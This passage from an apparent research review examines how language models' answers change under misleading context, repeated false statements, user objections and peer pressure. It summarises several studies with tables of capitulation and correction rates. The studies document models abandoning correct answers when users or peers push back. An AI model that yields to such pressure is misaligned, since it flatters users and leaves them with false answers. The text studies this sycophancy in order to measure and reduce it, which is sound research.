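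What counts as noise also depends on the purpose of the comparison. If researchers want to know how well a model knows a fact, differences between paraphrases are noise, and averaging removes them. But a flip distance belongs to one hidden state, produced by one prompt, so averaging over paraphrases would erase the differences it is supposed to measure. For flip distances, researchers should keep the prompt fixed and repeat only the uncertain part of the measurement, for example by retraining the probe on different questions or drawing new samples.

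A program calculates entropy, the logit margin and the flip distance directly from one run of the model, so they contain no noise apart from tiny rounding errors. If two of them rank the same predictions differently, noise is not the reason. Noise could much more plausibly explain weak correlations that involve probes, stated confidence or a breaking temperature estimated from ten samples.

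## Contradicting the model and putting it under pressure

Besides rewording a question, a prompt can make a claim about its answer, for example through a false statement, a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, or a user's objection. Local robustness only covers small changes, and these additions are not small. The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may move the hidden state as far as a new question would, so a large flip distance on the original prompt does not guarantee that the prediction will stay the same when the sentence is added.

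Giving way isn't always a fault either, because an objection can be evidence. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the answer is right after an objection = odds before × P(objection | right) / P(objection | wrong)

Suppose an answer is 90% likely to be right, or odds of 9 to 1. If users object to 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, an objection lowers the odds to 9 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 3 to 1, or 75%. The model should keep its answer but with less confidence. If a specialist objects to only 5% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, the odds fall to 0.5 to 1, or 33%, and the model should abandon the answer.

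A flip rate therefore can't distinguish gullibility from good judgement. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) counts capitulations, which are changes from a right answer to a wrong one, separately from corrections, which are changes from a wrong answer to a right one. A model that never changed its answer would avoid capitulations but also make no corrections.

### Repeating a false statement

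An early test came from Fastowski and Kasneci (2024), in *Understanding Knowledge Drift in LLMs through Misinformation*. They took TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly and put a false statement in front, such as "Alfred Hitchcock directed 2001: A Space Odyssey." They also tried an unrelated statement, and the same false statement repeated up to ten times. These are the percentages of questions the models still answered correctly:

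| Model | No statement | Unrelated statement | False statement | False statement ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7 | 95.8 | 92.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 98.2 | 91.4 | 78.1 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 86.6 | 51.6 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 82.9 | 73.4 | 35.9 | 15.8 |

Unrelated text lowered accuracy somewhat, but the false statement lowered it far more. Repeating the false statement lowered accuracy further, although ten copies of a sentence contain no more evidence than one. Asking for the "true and exact" answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy after ten repetitions to 81.0%, but raised LLaMA-2's by only two points.

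When a false statement led to a wrong answer, the model's uncertainty rose by up to 56.6%. When the statement was repeated, uncertainty fell to as much as 52.8% below its level on the unaltered prompts. Fastowski and Kasneci conclude that rising uncertainty is not a suitable way to detect manipulation.

A simple calculation shows why the alarm can fail. Suppose Canberra leads Sydney by 3 logits, no other token matters, and each repetition of the false statement shifts the margin by 2 logits towards Sydney:

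| Repetitions | Canberra's lead | Top answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | Canberra | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | Canberra | 0.58 |
| 2 | −1 | Sydney | 0.58 |
| 3 | −3 | Sydney | 0.19 |

Entropy is highest near a tie and doesn't depend on which answer is ahead. After three repetitions, entropy with Sydney ahead is exactly the same as it had been with Canberra ahead. The published averages don't track individual questions, because more questions move into the group answered wrongly as the repetitions increase.

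"Knowledge drift" is a misleading name for this effect. Fastowski and Kasneci acknowledge that the weights stay the same, so only the answers change. Knowledge drift resembles the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, also gave repeated statements higher truth ratings, but warns that the result may not hold for other models.

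### Asking about neighbouring facts

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, look for a way to predict which facts a model will abandon. In their example, a model consistently names Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switches to Jacob Palis when other speakers in the prompt agree on that name. Their pilot study used 995 questions on which Qwen3-30B had perfect self-consistency, with all 30 sampled answers correct. When they added interfering text, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

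One hypothesis is that a model can hold a fact in one of two states. In the structured state, it also answers questions about related facts correctly and consistently. In the unstructured state, it has memorised one isolated answer. Researchers can't observe this latent state directly, so they infer it from the model's answers to related questions. For the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital, these questions could be where Australia's parliament meets or which territory contains Canberra.

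Bayes' rule again gives the inference:

odds of the structured state = prior odds × P(neighbours correct | structured) / P(neighbours correct | unstructured)

Suppose a model answers each neighbouring question correctly 90% of the time in the structured state and 50% of the time in the unstructured one. If it gets all eight neighbours right, the odds of the structured state rise by a factor of (0.9 / 0.5)⁸, or about 110. This assumes the eight answers are independent given the state. Questions about one city overlap, so the real evidence would be weaker.

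Since nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, Xu and colleagues use a simpler score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief (NCB):

NCB = f × (f_1 × f_2 × … × f_m)^(1/m)

Here f is the share of samples that answer the target question correctly, and f_1 to f_m are the shares for the m neighbouring questions. If the model always answers "Canberra", so that f is 1, and its shares on three neighbours are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the score is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. A single neighbour that the model never gets right reduces the score to zero, however well it does on the others. Computing the score requires knowing the correct answer to every question, so it is better suited to studying what a model knows than to checking an answer nobody can verify.

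### How well the neighbours predict a collapse

For the main test, Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight neighbouring questions each. They kept only the facts on which a model had perfect self-consistency, then put the model under two kinds of pressure.

In the peer test, the model reads other speakers' comments before answering. In the source test, it reads text attributed to sources ranging from a friend to an academic paper. Some of the added text is false, and some gives true facts about a wrong but plausible answer, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer is Newton. The source test imitates a search system retrieving a document that contradicts what the model has learned.

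The table compares the 35% of facts with the lowest NCB and the 35% with the highest. It gives the percentage of the original accuracy lost after one interfering message.

| Model | Peers, low NCB | Peers, high NCB | Sources, low NCB | Sources, high NCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
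| OLMo-2-32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

Facts with a high score were more stable in all eight comparisons. However, knowing only which of the two groups a fact belonged to predicts failure on the peer test with an AUROC of 57% to 60%, calculated from these results. That is modest, although the test had already excluded every fact on which the samples disagreed. The main comparison is also only with self-consistency, which is 1 for all these facts. Token probability would be a stronger baseline because it can still vary when 30 samples agree.

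The most extreme 5% of facts gave mixed results. In the peer test, Qwen3-30B lost 51.0% of its accuracy on the lowest-scoring facts and 12.3% on the highest. The Thinking version lost 17.0% and 13.1%, respectively. Each group had at most 36 facts.

All the losses in the table are much smaller than the pilot's fall to 33.8%, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the interfering text. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3's accuracy on low-scoring facts fell from 97% with no wrong peers to 62% when the peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. On high-scoring facts, it fell from 98% to 81%. A single peer who gave the right answer markedly reduced the loss. More authoritative sources caused larger losses, especially on low-scoring facts.

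Reasoning did not reliably help. When Qwen2.5 wrote out its reasoning, its loss on low-scoring facts in the peer test rose from 25.7% to 31.6%. Asking a model to reconsider in a second turn helped in nearly every setting and reduced Qwen3's loss from 28.8% to 16.0%. The gap between high- and low-scoring facts did not clearly narrow as model size increased from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family.

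### Training a fact to survive context

Xu and colleagues also taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 facts that it had initially got wrong. Their method, Structure-Aware Training, starts with a model that has already learned the facts from paraphrases. A frozen copy answers each question without added text, while a second copy answers it with related or irrelevant text placed before it. The second copy is trained to reduce the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. For example, if the frozen copy gives Canberra a probability of 0.95 and the second copy gives it 0.70 after a paragraph about Sydney, training pushes the 0.70 towards 0.95.

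| Training | Accuracy, question alone | Accuracy, peer test | Accuracy, source test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of the fact | 92.4% | 20.1% | 41.6% |
| Questions with supporting evidence | 85.4% | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| Structure-Aware Training | 93.0% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

The models in the first and last rows do almost equally well on the questions alone, but one is almost three times as accurate under peer pressure. This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. The new method's accuracy on MMLU was 80.1%, slightly below the 82.9% for training on paraphrases.

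However, the stress tests contain only misleading text, so a model that ignored everything in its prompt would do very well on them but be useless for answering questions from up-to-date documents. Xu and colleagues recognise that their method could help a false belief withstand correction. Testing the method on prompts that correct the model's mistakes would show how serious this problem is.

### Familiar and unfamiliar fiction

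The effect of added text also depends on whether the model has seen anything like it before. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Familiar statements come from popular fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, while unfamiliar ones use invented names, such as the claim that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates.

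They put 100 such statements in a prompt, followed by a true statement, and asked whether the last one was true, false or neither. A model "retracts" a belief if it calls the statement true without the added text, but false or neither with it. These are the median retraction rates across 21 open models:

| Added statements | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like real statements | 51% | 49% |
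| Invented, with spelling patterns like fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Fictional | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional, true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Models retracted more facts when the added statements were unfamiliar, though the difference was smaller for medical facts. Matching the spelling patterns makes it less likely that odd letter combinations caused the difference. But "familiarity" here describes the added text, so the rates don't show that a model is less likely to retract familiar facts. The evidence for that is weaker and comes from an exploratory analysis, which found rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine, among the retracted facts in 15 of the 21 models.

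A retraction may also reflect the prompt rather than a loss of belief. After a hundred statements about places that don't exist, "neither true nor false" may be the kind of answer that seems to fit the prompt. Reporting "false" and "neither" separately would help to test this.

Dies and colleagues also measured retractions with probes on the hidden states and found rates below 8%. Here they retrained the probe with the made-up statements labelled as true, but the model never read those statements before the fact being tested. The low rates therefore reflect the probe's boundary between true and untrue statements, not the effect of misleading text on the model. They don't show that the model's internal beliefs stayed stable while its answers changed.

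### Objections from users and peers

Jawaid and colleagues tested how ten models that process images and text respond to objections. A program generated pictures of shapes and physical scenes with exact answers. After the model answered, a simulated user either asserted a different answer, with or without a reason, or vaguely suggested that the model's answer might be wrong. The asserted answer was false if the model had been right and true if it had been wrong.

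In a separate test on open-ended questions, the model saw three peers who all gave the same answer and the same justification. Again, the peers were wrong when the model had been right and right when it had been wrong. These are the percentages of answers that changed, after subtracting the changes that occurred when the experimenters only asked for a final answer:

| Model | Capitulation, user | Correction, user | Capitulation, peers | Correction, peers |
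|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.2 | 15.4 | 9.9 | 77.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 16.4 | 77.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9 | 58.4 | 12.0 | 78.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.4 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.6 | 58.3 | 61.3 | 84.4 |
| Inkling | 72.8 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 72.1 |

The capitulation and correction rates come from different questions, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of judgement. Gemini rarely gave in to a user, but it also rejected most true corrections. Inkling gave up most of its right answers and accepted a smaller share of true corrections. In the peer test, every model yielded to its peers more often when they were right.

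By contrast, adding visual noise to the images lowered accuracy by at most 6.1 points. Real answers from other models also caused few capitulations. The effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for five of the ten models, while corrections rose by 9 to 35 points.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on 700 four-option multiple-choice questions. Each correct answer was followed by eight objections in random order, such as "Are you sure?" and a claim that most people disagree. Models with higher initial accuracy did not always keep a larger share of their correct answers. Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy, at 95%, but changed 52% of its correct answers at least once, while GPT-5.1 started at 83% and changed only 6%.

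Studies seem to disagree about how well appeals to authority work. Li and colleagues found that a user claiming to be an expert was the least effective challenge for most models, while suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found that appealing to authority was the most effective challenge. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to judge which of two responses was better, then challenged the verdicts. When the challenge favoured the response the model had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed overall, and 74% changed when the challenge cited experts.

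The wording probably explains much of this difference. Li and colleagues' expert says that the answer is wrong but doesn't name another. Dutta and Moharir's experts favour a particular response, and a judge choosing between two responses has only one other to switch to. Judging quality also leaves more room for opinion than answering a factual question does.

The 74% is also a worst case. When Dutta and Moharir chose the favoured response without regard to the original verdict, 19.4% of verdicts changed overall and 31.7% changed under authority. About half of those challenges would have supported the existing verdict, giving the judge little reason to change it. A neutral request to reconsider changed none of 200 verdicts, so keeping a verdict when asked again is poor evidence that a judge would resist an argument. Verdicts that matched human preferences were only somewhat more stable than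 those that didn't. In the test where every challenge opposed the verdict, 45% of the matching verdicts changed, compared with 54% of the others.

### Confidence before and after a challenge

If confidence measured how firmly a model holds an answer, the least confident answers should change most often. Li and colleagues found a pattern in this direction, with flip rates of 9.3% for the least confident third of correct answers, 6.7% for the middle third and 6.2% for the most confident third. But each third contained 193 answers, so the highest and lowest rates correspond to 18 and 12 flips. The 95% margin of error on the 3-point difference is about 5 points either way, so the result is compatible with no relationship or with a substantial one.

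They computed confidence from token probabilities, but the formula makes the range look narrower than it is. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, "The", "correct", "answer", a colon and the chosen letter. If the model is certain of the first four, the score is

confidence = (probability of the letter)^(1/5)

A letter with a probability of 0.25 then gets a score of 0.76, and one with 0.5 gets 0.87. The most probable of four options always has a probability of at least 0.25, so the reported range of 75% to 100% covers almost every possible score. Li and colleagues attribute the high scores to overconfidence caused by reasoning, but the formula could produce much of the effect.

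As with Platt scaling, a narrower range doesn't change the ranking by itself. It becomes a problem if other variation is large in comparison, for example if the probability of the fixed words changes with the answer's format. The narrower range also can't explain why the scores had an AUROC of only 57% for correctness.

Stated confidence can also hide differences that probabilities would reveal. A model may write "95" both for an answer with a probability of 0.99 and for one with a probability of 0.70. Dutta and Moharir's judges stated a confidence between 70 and 100 for every verdict, including the many that changed. Dutta and Moharir conclude that confidence can't identify unreliable verdicts, but the range alone doesn't establish this, because verdicts rated 72 might still change more often than those rated 98.

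In the same experiment, initial disagreement between the two judges did predict changes. Where they had agreed, 43% of verdicts changed, compared with 75% where they had disagreed. They disagreed on only 17 of the 100 pairs, but the gap is large. The stated confidence may therefore not have reflected uncertainty that a comparison between models could detect. A direct test would record the probability of each answer and the stated confidence before an objection, then calculate how well each measure predicts capitulation.

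Jawaid and colleagues measured how much stated confidence changed between the first answer and the second. The average moved by no more than 0.079 for any model in any version of the peer test. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it rose from 0.917 to 0.951 when the peers were unanimous, although the model switched away from most of its right answers. Increases and decreases can cancel out in an average, and the two values may refer to different answers, so this result doesn't show whether low initial confidence would have predicted the changes in answers. Dutta and Moharir, by contrast, found that when a verdict changed after a challenge that opposed it, confidence fell 81% of the time. Across all such changes, it fell by an average of 4.9 points.

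High confidence in a new answer can be reasonable. With two possible answers, moving from 92% confidence in one to 95% in the other requires evidence about 220 times as likely if the second is right as if the first is. Three independent peers could provide about that much evidence if each were six times as likely to give the second answer when it is right as when it is wrong, since 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. But the peers in this experiment repeated the same justification, which should have suggested that they weren't independent.
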